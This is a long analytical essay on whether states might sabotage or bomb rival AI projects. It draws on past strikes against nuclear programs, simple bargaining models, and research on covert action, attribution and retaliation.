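China tested its bomb on October 16. The fallout showed that the bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium. They had mistaken a plant at Baotou, which made fuel and other materials, for a plutonium reactor. They also thought that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which had supplied the uranium, was not yet producing enough for a bomb. An attack based on these beliefs could have killed many people at Baotou without disrupting the supply of enriched uranium.

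Chinese leaders suspected an attack was possible. According to Chinese accounts, they considered postponing the test while they built reserve plants farther inland, but Mao chose to go ahead. Fear of attack may therefore have brought the test forward. China exploded a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after that test.

The worst American fears did not come true. On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept its arsenal small for decades. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. The Soviet Union, however, had grown more worried about China. In August 1969, after border fighting between the two countries, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. The United States made clear that it opposed an attack, and none took place.

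### The five cases compared

| Case | What the attacker did | What it got wrong or did not know | Time gained | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Vemork), 1943–44 | Commando raid, bombing, sinking of a ferry | Germany had largely given up on a wartime bomb | A few months from the raid; production ended after the bombing | Repaired the plant, then tried to move the heavy water |
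| Iraq, 1979–81 | Sabotage in France, then a declared air strike | Whether the reactor could have supplied a bomb | About 6 months from sabotage; perhaps 4 years or more from bombing | Began a larger secret program |
| Syria, 2007 | Unacknowledged air strike | Where Syria would separate plutonium | Program never resumed | Denied the reactor and did not retaliate |
| Iran, 2020–26 | Sabotage and killings, then declared air strikes | Where the enriched uranium and the newest plant are | Months from sabotage; estimates for the strikes run from months to three years | Enriched to 60 percent, fought back, ended most inspections |
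| China, 1963–64 | Nothing, after studying raids and bombing | Which plants supplied the bomb | None (an attack might have gained 4–5 years) | Tested a bomb in October 1964 |

Five cases are too few to prove that one method works better than another, and the attackers did not choose their methods at random. They tended to try sabotage first and to bomb when sabotage had failed or time was running out. Bombing looks more effective partly because in Iraq and Syria it hit the weapons program's weakest point, a single reactor. In Iran, bombing destroyed far more equipment, but the results were less certain.

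### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI projects in the United States and China resemble Iran's program more than Syria's, because their computing power is spread over many sites. A country that put most of its AI effort into one campus would be more like Syria, but it is unlikely to be the rival a great power fears most.

The survival of the product is a greater problem with AI than with uranium, because an attacker could never be sure of having destroyed the last copy of a model's weights. Iran's 440 kg of enriched uranium has to be stored somewhere, and destroying it would eliminate it for good. The saboteurs on Lake Tinn relied on the same being true of heavy water.

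Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor held fuel, and an attacker of an AI training facility would have a similar reason to strike before a training run ended. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer could resume from the last saved copy of the model, whereas Iraq had to start again.

The nuclear record makes delay look more valuable than it may be for AI. Israel's bombing gained it several years in Iraq and Syria, during which an invasion and a civil war ended the danger. In the model of strikes on computing power discussed earlier, a late attack gains at most about three years, which leaves less time for an unexpected event to do the same. But even six months could be useful in such a fast-moving field if governments already had an agreement or a safety measure that needed only a little more time.

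The lesson that probably applies best to AI is that attackers misjudged their targets. Governments were wrong about what a plant was for or how close its owner was to a bomb, even though a reactor has a recognizable shape and needs unusual materials. A data center reveals much less, so a state that attacked one could easily repeat the experience of the Allies at Vemork, who lost lives trying to stop a project that Germany did not consider urgent.

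Targets of attacks also tend to become harder to monitor. Iraq hid its work, Iran shut out most inspectors, and Yandex has already opened a data center at a secret location. This secrecy would especially matter to a state that feared loss of control over AI, because it would want to know what safeguards its rival was using. A secret, rushed project would probably have fewer safeguards.

Even the expectation of an attack can worsen an arms race. Arquilla describes a "Copenhagen complex" in Germany before the First World War. The British had attacked Copenhagen in 1801 and 1807 to keep the Danish fleet out of French hands, and German leaders feared a similar attack on their own fleet. Britain never made one, but the fear led Germany to build warships faster. In 1897, Germany had less than a fifth as many large warships as Britain. Ten years later, it had nearly half as many of the newest battleships.

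The Chinese case is the closest to a rivalry between great powers, and most of the American arguments against attacking China's nuclear program in 1964 apply more strongly to AI today. China could not strike American cities then, but the two countries can now destroy each other's cities, so either would take a much greater risk by bombing the other's data centers. The Soviet Union, the third great power that might have helped the United States in 1964, refused, and no country is an obvious candidate for that role in AI.

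American officials could accept a Chinese bomb because they expected to deter China from using it, but this reasoning may not apply to AI. It would still apply if an AI made a rival richer and militarily stronger but left nuclear deterrence intact. It would fail if the AI could disable the other side's nuclear forces, or if its own makers could not control it, since threats against the rival government would not restrain an AI that government did not control. Kennedy's advisers could at least estimate what a few Chinese bombs would do, because the United States had hundreds of similar ones. A government watching a rival's training run would have to judge whether it could accept the result before anyone had seen the finished model.

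## How a state weighs waiting, sabotage and overt attack

Waiting is hard for a state that expects a rival's AI to leave it unable to deter anything. It would want the rival to promise not to exploit its new power, but the rival would struggle to make such a promise believable.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons rational leaders may fail to find one. Each side may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and have an incentive to misrepresent them. Or the two sides may be unable to commit to a settlement they both prefer.

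Preventive war arises from a commitment problem. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it can demand better terms for itself once it is stronger, and no higher authority will hold it to the old ones. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. This mechanism can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other, so better intelligence alone would not solve the problem.

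In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles. A penalty that looks heavy today may mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government's aims can also change, because new leaders take over or the prospect of dominance tempts the old ones.

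Expensive gestures, which governments often use to prove their sincerity, don't work well here. They are convincing only if an insincere government would not pay for them, but an aggressive state would, because it intends to use its coming dominance and so gains even more than a restrained state from avoiding a preventive attack. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only if it keeps its word, such as assets placed in escrow, but those assets would have to be worth more to the state than dominating everyone else. AI systems that refused to help attack other countries would be a stronger guarantee, but nobody can yet build them reliably, and rivals would also need proof that the state had no secret systems that would help.

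Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure whether AI can provide such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether the United States would abuse it. Reassurance then only has to bring the perceived danger below the level at which an attack seems worthwhile.

If a state fears that its rival will lose control of an AI, a promise of restraint does not address that fear, because the rival's government could be sincere and still lose control. The threatened state would need evidence that the project was safe.

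### How limited conflict can avert a war

Hassling is limited conflict, short of war, that slows a rival's rise. Many officials and scholars consider it dangerous because a misstep can escalate the conflict. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, argues that it can also avert a preventive war. Weakening the rising state makes the coming shift in power smaller, which gives the other state less reason to fight now.

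A companion paper, Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, contains a simple model of this:

1. The rising state decides how large a project to build.
2. The threatened state accepts the project, hassles it or goes to war.
3. If there is no war, the threatened state proposes how to divide whatever the two are disputing.
4. The rising state accepts the offer or fights with the strength it then has.

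As an invented example, suppose the disputed asset is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by going to war, and each would have an even chance of winning today. The project would raise the rising state's chance to 80 percent. Hassling can cut that to 55 percent, but the threatened state would lose 12.5 by doing it.

If the threatened state accepts the project, the rising state can later expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and will accept no less, so the threatened state keeps 30. War now gives each side 50 − 10 = 40. An even split would be better for both than war, but the rising state would not stick to it after growing stronger. After hassling, the rising state can expect only 55 − 10 = 45 from a war. The threatened state therefore keeps 55, or 42.5 after subtracting the 12.5 it loses by hassling.

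| Threatened state's response | Rising state gets | Threatened state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the project | 70 | 30 |
| Hassle | 45 | 42.5 |
| Go to war now | 40 | 40 |

Hassling therefore leaves both sides better off than war. Without it, the threatened state would tolerate a project that raised its rival's chance of victory by up to 20 percentage points, which is the sum of the two sides' war costs. Hassling raises that limit to 32.5 points.

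Limited conflict may also help in other ways. In Schram and Yoder's model in *Putting Yourself Out There*, the availability of limited responses rules out war, and a rising state can show that it means no harm by holding back. They think this contradicts the common argument that states often wage preventive war by mistake against rivals with no hostile intent. *Hassling as Money Burning* suggests that if hassling would continue after a war, victory is less valuable and so less tempting.

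The historical support for the theory is mixed. Schram applies it to Israel's strike on Syria in 2007, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The operations in Iraq and Ukraine ended in full-scale invasions, so hassling at best postponed those wars. The model in the companion paper assumes that the threatened state can see how large the project is and knows what hassling will achieve. A state is unlikely to know either about a training facility.

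The Syrian case was an air strike, so hassling evidently includes limited overt attacks as well as sabotage. But a strike on a nuclear power's data centers could start the war its planners hoped to avoid.

### How a better ability to hassle can backfire

*When Deterrence Fails* treats part of a state's ability to hassle as public, because rivals can observe its past operations and military exercises, and part as private, such as an undisclosed cyberweapon or the leaders' willingness to use it. The rising state therefore doesn't know exactly how large a project it can build before it provokes a war. Schram finds that improving the public part can leave a state worse off if some of its ability stays hidden.

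This can happen when the rising state becomes bolder. In one of Schram's numerical examples, the rising state thinks its opponent is 80 percent likely to be skilled at hassling and 20 percent likely to be less skilled. It can build a cautious project, which either type of opponent would only hassle, or a bold one, which the less skilled type would go to war over. The table gives the rising state's expected payoffs, calculated from Schram's figures, with the disputed asset again worth 100.

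| | Before the opponent's ability improves | After it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious project | 39.5 | 17 |
| Bold project | 36 | 24 |
| Rising state's choice | Cautious | Bold |
| Chance of war | 0 | 20% |

After the improvement, a capable opponent can undo most of a cautious project. It will also tolerate a much larger project before it prefers war, so the rising state takes the risk of building one. The capable opponent's payoff falls from 45 to 40, which is no better than its payoff from fighting.

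A public improvement can also backfire by making the threatened state predictable. If the state's public ability improves so much that the hidden part hardly matters, it can no longer bluff about when it would go to war, and the rising state can build right up to that point. In the model, a public improvement can backfire only in these two ways.

Schram infers from the case of Iraq that American skill at limited attacks encouraged Saddam Hussein to take the risk that ended in the 2003 invasion. In December 1998, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days after Iraq had turned away inspectors. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike, and that he had worried more about inspectors exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. One of his advisers had also expected the Americans to use air strikes rather than troops. Schram's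 inference is plausible, but nobody can know whether Saddam would have let the inspectors in if the United States had been less skilled at limited attacks.

A government known for its cyber operations could have the same effect on a rival's AI project. If the rival expected nothing worse than sabotage, it might build something it would not have dared to under threat of war. Extremely effective sabotage would avoid this problem, because the rival gains nothing from a project that an opponent can ruin with almost no effort or risk. But Schram doubts that states can often achieve this, since a determined rival may accept huge losses or find countermeasures.

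### Comparing the three options

The next example is also constructed, and its numbers are not estimates. Let p be the probability that the feared harm occurs if the state does nothing, and L the size of that harm. Sabotage removes a share s of the risk and costs C. Overt attack removes a share o and costs K. Both costs include expected retaliation. The expected losses are then:

- Waiting: pL
- Sabotage: p(1 − s)L + C
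- Overt attack: p(1 − o)L + K

Suppose L = 100, sabotage removes 30 percent of the risk at a cost of 7, and overt attack removes 70 percent at a cost of 45.

| Probability of harm (p) | Loss from waiting | Loss from sabotage | Loss from overt attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 14 | 48 | Wait |
| 50% | 50 | 42 | 60 | Sabotage |
| 98% | 98 | 75.6 | 74.4 | Overt attack |

Sabotage is better than waiting when psL exceeds C, which here means a probability above 7/30, or about 0.23. Overt attack is better than sabotage when the extra risk it removes, p(o − s)L, exceeds its extra cost, K − C, which here means a probability above 38/40, or 0.95.

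If the harm is twice as large (L = 200), these thresholds fall to 0.12 and 0.475. At L = 1,000, overt attack becomes the best option before the probability reaches 0.1. Two governments that agree on how likely a disaster is may therefore disagree about attacking, because one thinks the disaster would be a setback and the other thinks it would destroy the country.

An attack can also lead to harm just as extreme. Suppose 40 of the 45 units in K represent a 4 percent chance of a nuclear war that would do 1,000 units of harm. If the chance were 8 percent, K would be 85, and the threshold at L = 1,000 would double to about 0.2.

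The three doubts that Patell and Guest describe all affect p. If a rival assigns a 50 percent chance to each step (dominance is possible, the United States achieves it, and the United States then abuses it), p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, and the rival waits. If it assigns 80 percent to each, p is about 0.51 and the rival turns to sabotage. Modestly reassuring the rival on each point could therefore change its decision.

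A state that waits can also prepare. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. If such preparations halved L from 100 to 50, sabotage would be worthwhile only above a probability of 0.47, and overt attack would not be worthwhile at any probability. The state would have to add the cost of the preparations to its cost of waiting.

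A state can easily overestimate how much risk an attack would remove, because an attack may delay a project without ending the danger. Levy, a political scientist, describes a similar doubt in Britain in 1936, when Germany was rearming. According to the historical argument he summarizes, British leaders rejected military action partly because they feared it would not solve their security problems.

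### When better security removes the middle option

Suppose the project's owner improves its security so that sabotage removes only 10 percent of the risk, with L at 100 and everything else unchanged. Sabotage would then beat waiting only above a probability of 0.7, but overt attack already beats waiting at 0.64, so sabotage is never the best choice.

| Probability of harm (p) | Best choice before the improvement | Best choice after it |
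|---|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.23 to 0.64 | Sabotage | Wait |
| 0.64 to 0.95 | Sabotage | Overt attack |
| Above 0.95 | Overt attack | Overt attack |

*Against racing to AGI* warns that large projects, perhaps with state backing, may use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software, and may keep saboteurs out with guards and better surveillance. MAIM would then depend on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

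According to the paper, even imperfect security would have this effect if it stopped some of the rivals from carrying out sabotage or from doing enough damage with it. In the example, if sabotage removes 20 percent of the risk instead of 30, the threshold for overt attack falls from 0.95 to 0.76. Sabotage may already be weaker than MAIM assumes, since few cyberattacks have had a very large impact, even in wars involving leading cyber powers.

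But between 0.23 and 0.64, better security makes peace more likely, because a rival that would have sabotaged the project now leaves it alone. Whether better security is dangerous therefore depends on how alarmed the rival already is.

The effect of having sabotage as an option also depends on how the facility's owner reacts. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) gives an example in which a challenger, here the owner, faces one of two types of defender. One type goes to war whether or not it can hassle the challenger (use limited force, such as sabotage), and the other goes to war only if it can't. The challenger goes ahead in either case because war is worth 0.1 to it and holding back is worth nothing. If war were worse for the challenger than holding back, it would hold back once hassling was no longer an option.

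An owner might thus give up a well-protected project if it expected the project to cause a war. But it would have to believe that the rival would attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, so the owner could not safely dismiss the threat.

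Governments can hardly ask AI developers to keep their security weak, because the measures that hinder sabotage also protect model weights from thieves and terrorists. An owner could also protect its project against missiles, for example by spreading it over many sites. In the example, overt attack is never the best choice at L = 100 if it removes less than 45 percent of the risk.

### What the calculation leaves out

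The formula assumes that a state decides only once, but in practice a state can often wait for better evidence. Suppose p is 0.5 and the state could find out for certain whether the project is dangerous before it acts. Sabotage now has an expected loss of 42. If the state waits, it attacks overtly at a loss of 75 if the project proves dangerous, and loses nothing otherwise. Waiting is therefore better, with an expected loss of 37.5.

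Time pressure can make waiting the worse choice. If, after the delay, sabotage would remove only 20 percent of the risk and overt attack only 50 percent, the average loss from waiting would be 43.5, slightly worse than from sabotage now. A state that expects its opportunity to close soon may therefore act on evidence it considers inadequate.

Intelligence may be wrong about the target as well as the danger. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of those capabilities are often imprecise. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. If the chance of such a mistake is 40 percent, an overt attack that would otherwise remove 70 percent of the risk removes only 42 percent on average.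 At L = 100, the attack's expected benefit is then at most 42, which is always less than its cost of 45.

Mistakes can also lead a state to do too little. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but could also lead them to ignore a real danger.

The choice also depends on what the rival does. It may rebuild in secret, retaliate against the attacker's own AI projects or, as in Schram's model, choose the size of its project according to the response it expects. The attacker can also try sabotage first and keep an overt attack in reserve, as several governments did against nuclear programs. This gives it a second chance if sabotage fails, but the failed attempt may alert the rival and make a later strike less effective.

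Allies can change every term in the formula. They may host the facilities that a rival wants to destroy, or refuse to support an attack. They may also be more willing to attack than the state is. Stuxnet, for example, may have helped restrain Israel, an effect that an estimate of the damage to centrifuges would not include. In AI, the most important third party may be Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

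## How secrecy changes the risk of retaliation

A government cannot retaliate for sabotage it never notices. If it does notice, secrecy may still protect the attacker, because the government may be unsure whom to punish, or may know and prefer to say nothing. Political scientists have studied both possibilities through historical cases and survey experiments, and disagree about how much secrecy protects attackers.

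### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. According to Winter-Levy (2019), *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, the CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part and that they flew more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. The US government could have exposed the Soviet Union but kept the secret, and the documents became public only about half a century later.

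The political scientist Austin Carson explains this behavior in *Secret Wars* (2018), the book that Winter-Levy reviews. Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep a limited war from growing, and that secrecy helped in two ways. It shielded leaders from hawks at home, who might have demanded a wider war if they had known that Soviet pilots were killing Americans. It also communicated intent, because a state that intervenes but hides its role shows its rival that it cares about the outcome and wants to avoid an open confrontation. The rival can see this because its intelligence services usually detect the operation, even when its public does not.

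Carson calls the rival's silence collusion, although the two sides seldom discuss it. He borrows a comparison to theater from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The governments are actors who can see backstage, while the public sees only the performance, a limited war.

Carson's other cases run from the 1930s to the American occupation of Iraq. In the Spanish Civil War, Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's secret involvement and adjusted its own to avoid strengthening hawks in Britain and France. In Vietnam, the United States fought openly in the south and the north but kept its operations in Laos secret. In the 1980s, the press widely reported American aid to Afghan rebels. Carson calls this kind of case an open secret and thinks that refusing to acknowledge it still signals some restraint. Israel's long silence about its 2007 strike on Syria's reactor fits this pattern.

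### Objections to Carson's theory

Carson's explanation fits both the outcome and the decision-making in 12 of the 16 interventions he studied. Three political scientists in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020) admired the book but questioned how far its argument applies.

John Schuessler's objection matters most for AI. He points out that the great powers in these cases cared enough to intervene but could accept defeat. A government that thinks defeat would be worse than a larger war has little reason to help its rival keep the conflict small, so Schuessler doubts that the theory would apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Carson replies that leaders who want to avoid a large war can still end up in one through a series of small retaliatory steps, so they value anything that gives them more control.

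Jessica Weeks asks why a democratic leader would respond secretly and risk looking passive. Voters who don't know about the response may think their government has done nothing, and if they find out, they may feel deceived. She notes that most of the covert interventions by democracies in Carson's book accompanied an open one. Carson accepts the point but suggests that a closed briefing can reassure hawkish legislators. Weeks also suspects that autocracies take more risks and keep secrets more easily, which could explain some of the pattern Carson attributes to fear of escalation. He answers that autocrats and democratic leaders have both intervened covertly, citing Adolf Hitler, Leonid Brezhnev and Harry Truman.

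Dan Reiter adds that big operations are hard to hide. China could not have driven American forces back in Korea in 1950 with a small secret intervention, so it sent a large army and called the soldiers volunteers. Winter-Levy thinks Carson says too little about how much harder it has become to hide operations since then, now that anyone can buy satellite images and private researchers can identify foreign agents.

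Victims also accuse their attackers in public more often than the theory suggests. *Can you have it both ways* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) cites Estonia, which blamed Russia for a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, and Ukraine, which released photographs in 2014 to prove that Russian soldiers were fighting in its east. An attacker may therefore hope that the victim will collude in keeping an attack secret, but cannot assume it.

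### How certain people want to be before they retaliate

Historical cases rarely show what a government would have done if an attack had been more or less secret. Survey experiments address this by giving similar groups of people slightly different versions of an invented attack. They measure the response people say they want, which can differ from what leaders do.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, varied whether the attack was cyber or kinetic, how much damage it did, how certain the government was about who did it, and when the government reached that conclusion. Certainty and timing, which they treat as the two parts of covertness, influenced support for retaliation the most. The scale of the damage made no detectable difference, and support was high across all versions of the attack.

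Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70 percent sure that China had carried out a cyberattack in one scenario, and 40 percent sure that Britain had in the other. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. The researchers put the threshold for public support at about 60 percent certainty, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*. People needed more certainty to support retaliation against allies than against rivals, and this difference was larger among Republicans than among Democrats.

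Other surveys contradict the finding that damage and means matter little. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave in which Americans chose harsher responses to more harmful cyberattacks, especially if people died. Respondents also favored a harsh response to billions of dollars of economic damage, the kind of harm an attack on a data center would do. Good Authority, a political science website, reports a survey in which 42 percent of Americans would order airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed thousands, compared with 55 percent after a conventional attack with the same death toll.

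The word "cyberattack" may explain part of this disagreement. People may assume that nobody can be sure who carried out a cyberattack, and so hold back from retaliating. Hedgecock and Sukin stated separately how certain it was who was responsible, which would reduce the effect of the means of attack itself.

### Whether a denial helps when the culprit is obvious

An attacker can deny responsibility even if the evidence against it is strong. Two teams tested whether such denials reduce the desire to retaliate and reached different conclusions.

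Pischedda and Cheon, in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, describe an experiment with 854 US residents in May 2022. Respondents read a scenario about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences", and intelligence agencies thought Russia was probably responsible but could not rule out an accident. Half the respondents read that Russia claimed responsibility, and the other half read that Russia denied it. The denial made no statistically significant difference to support for an airstrike on a Russian base or for war against Russian forces in Ukraine, but it made people less willing to give in to Russia's demands.

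*Denying the Obvious* reports three experiments on attacks that are covert in name only. Each used a scenario in which foreign warships sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and the country responsible either admitted or denied it.

- In the first, 954 people read that independent observers had identified the ships as Iranian. A denial lowered the desire for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Support for airstrikes fell by 22 percent and support for war by 19 percent.
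- In the second, with 477 people, the ships were from Qatar, which has better relations with the United States. The effect was about 50 percent larger.
- In the third, 492 people read that Iran was responsible and saw much stronger evidence, including satellite images and testimony from the crews. The effect shrank to less than a quarter of its size in the first experiment and fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

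Doubt about who was responsible explained the largest part of the effect in the first two experiments, and even in the third, some people believed Iran's denial. A denial also made people worry less about America's reputation, perhaps because an attacker that denies an act is not openly daring the victim to respond.

### West Point cadets and deniable attacks

Future officers might react differently from the public. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In the scenario, an attack in Somalia caused 12 casualties, four of them American soldiers and eight of them civilians. It was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, carried out by the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. The cadets chose one response from a list that ran from doing nothing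 to a physical attack on a state.

Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it was more overt than the original attack, either by answering a cyberattack with physical force or by targeting a state instead of its proxy. By this measure, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0 percent after an armed attack. But deniability made the harshest response less popular. 27 percent of cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran if its army had carried out the original attack, compared with 7 percent if insurgents sponsored by Iran had done it, although most cadets thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong.

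Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but milder. They reason that taking another step up the escalation ladder carries little risk for a state near the bottom and more for one near the top.

The first half of this conclusion depends heavily on how Sukin and Hedgecock counted escalation. An armed attack by the Iranian army is already as overt as the scenario allows, so no response to it could count as escalation. A cadet who wanted to bomb the insurgents regardless of what they had done would count as escalating after a cyberattack and as responding in kind after an armed one. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge part of this problem and compare their results with what random choices would produce.

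| Attack by insurgents sponsored by Iran | Cadets who escalated | Escalation if cadets had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 54% | 43% |
| Armed attack | 9% | 29% |

The choices were clearly not random, but cadets who would have used the same force in every case still influence the comparison. A cyberattack also did not significantly change the share of cadets who wanted some kind of military response. The study's most useful result may be that about a third of cadets answered a cyberattack with physical force, which means an attacker cannot count on retaliation staying in cyberspace.

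### Why the results differ

| Study | What respondents knew about the attacker | Effect of more secrecy or deniability |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgecock and Sukin | Their government's stated certainty | Less support for retaliation |
| Jardine and colleagues | A percentage of certainty | Less support for retaliation |
| Pischedda and Cheon | Probably Russia, but perhaps an accident | No significant difference |
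| *Denying the Obvious*, first two experiments | Independent observers identified the ships | Less support for escalation |
| *Denying the Obvious*, third experiment | Several sources gave strong evidence | Small reduction, not quite significant |
| Sukin and Hedgecock | The attacker, but not always its sponsor | More escalation by their measure, fewer attacks on Iran |

Much of the conflict between the cadet study and the public surveys comes from differences in what they measured. The surveys measured how much force people wanted, while the cadet study also measured whether the response exceeded the original attack. A physical attack on a small group of insurgents can be more severe than a cyberattack and still be far milder than bombing Iran. The two kinds of study mostly agree that deniability reduces support for the harshest options.

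The disagreement about denials is harder to settle, but the attacker's strength is probably one reason for it. Pischedda and Cheon asked about fighting Russia, a nuclear power, and many people may have rejected that whether or not Russia admitted to the explosion. Iran and Qatar are much weaker, so opinions have more room to change. Good Authority's *Americans are united on retaliating against Russian cyberattacks* reports that respondents in a separate survey about Russian cyberattacks mentioned Russia's nuclear weapons and the fear of a third world war as reasons for restraint.

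Putin's warning may also have convinced people of Russia's guilt before they read the denial. But if so, the possibility of an accident should have made the denial more believable. Nobody has run the same scenario with both a strong and a weak attacker, so these explanations remain guesses.

None of the experiments is a good guide to how a president would decide. Except for the cadets, who would graduate as junior officers, the respondents were members of the American public. They faced no consequences and made a single choice, whereas a real crisis can last for weeks and include several rounds of retaliation. Leaders usually have better intelligence than the public, so doubt about the culprit may restrain them less. Leaders may also care even more than the public about reputation, which could make a rival's denial more useful to them.

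### What states have done after cyberattacks

States have historically shown more restraint than the surveys might suggest. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites a study of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, in which most responses were minor and close in severity to the original attack. Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases in which a state answered cyber operations with physical force, both against non-state groups: an American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas in 2019.

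Borghard and Lonergan think practical limits explain much of this. A government that wants to retaliate with a serious cyberattack may not have one ready, because it must prepare for each important target long in advance. Using physical force instead seems excessive when the original attack did limited damage.

Governments may also choose restraint. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research on the Gulf states, which tended to choose responses that saved face and calmed the situation even when they were confident they knew who had attacked them. Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, sees a similar choice for Western governments facing deniable Russian sabotage, such as damage to undersea cables in the Baltic. They can play down an incident in public, which avoids a confrontation but may leave Russia's message unanswered.

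This record may not last. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) contrasts it with the view that states are moving closer to causing deaths and major destruction through cyberattacks in peacetime. Victims have also held back partly because the damage was too small to justify force. That reason would no longer hold if a victim believed that a cyberattack had made it lose its lead in a technology it considered decisive.

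### Mistaking an accident for sabotage, or sabotage for an accident

No state is known to have attacked a rival's frontier AI project, so we can only infer how these findings would apply to such an attack. The clearest difference is that respondents in the experiments usually knew an attack had taken place, while a developer whose training run fails may not know that it was attacked.

People often blame an enemy before they have good evidence. When the American battleship *Maine* sank in Havana harbor in 1898, Pischedda and Cheon recount, its loss became a rallying cry for war with Spain, although nobody knew whether Spain was responsible. More recently, Georgia Tech reports, news stories described an employee's mistake at a Florida water plant as a major cyberattack.

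Anger makes this error more likely. Pischedda and colleagues told some participants that terrorists had attacked the participants' own country, and told others that the target was a different country. Everyone was given the same evidence, which pointed to one armed group without proving its guilt. Participants who were told their own country had been attacked were more likely to blame the armed group with confidence, partly because they were angrier. Pischedda and colleagues add that angry people may be too quick to rule out an accident.

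How much a government suspects its rival beforehand also matters. As an invented example, suppose a training run fails without explanation 20 percent of the time if nobody interferes and 60 percent of the time if somebody does. Before the run, the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance of sabotage. After a failure, it should raise that to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 percent

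A government that initially put the chance of sabotage at 40 percent should now put it at 67 percent. The evidence is the same in both cases, but only this government is above the 60 percent certainty at which Americans in the survey supported retaliation. It would still have to work out who was responsible. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its main rival was responsible for any sabotage that occurred, it should be about 53 percent certain (0.67 × 0.8) that the rival sabotaged it.

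MAIM could make governments quicker to suspect sabotage when a system fails, because they would already expect it. A government might then retaliate for a software bug against a rival that had done nothing. The rival's denial would be true, but it might not convince the victim, because a guilty government would probably deny involvement too.

Mistaking sabotage for an accident is safer in the short term than mistaking an accident for sabotage, because the victim does not retaliate. But the saboteur may interpret the victim's inaction as deliberate restraint and become bolder. If the victim later discovers several operations at once, it may respond to all of them together. Hedgecock and Sukin found that the timing of attribution affects support for retaliation, but their experiment did not cover a series of attacks discovered years later.

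Better monitoring of training runs would reduce both errors, but it might not deter attacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* presents a formal model in which deterrence can weaken when a defender gets better at detecting attacks that are hard to attribute. A developer that learned to recognize tampering but could not trace it might be in that position.

### When an intrusion looks like preparation for an attack

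A government that wants the option of sabotaging a training run in a crisis needs access to the developer's systems well beforehand, and so does a government that only wants to spy. Borghard and Lonergan quote Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, as saying that planners at US Cyber Command judged the first 90 percent of the work to be the same for reconnaissance, defense and attack.

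A developer that discovers an intruder may be unable to tell what the intruder intended. It may mistake ordinary espionage for the first stage of a larger attack, perhaps one that would include missiles. This mistake would be especially dangerous during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, when both governments would already be looking for signs of war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* puts espionage and sabotage on separate rungs of its escalation ladder, but the victim may be unable to tell which one its rival is carrying out. If the rival privately said that an operation was only espionage, the victim would find that hard to believe, since a saboteur would say the same.

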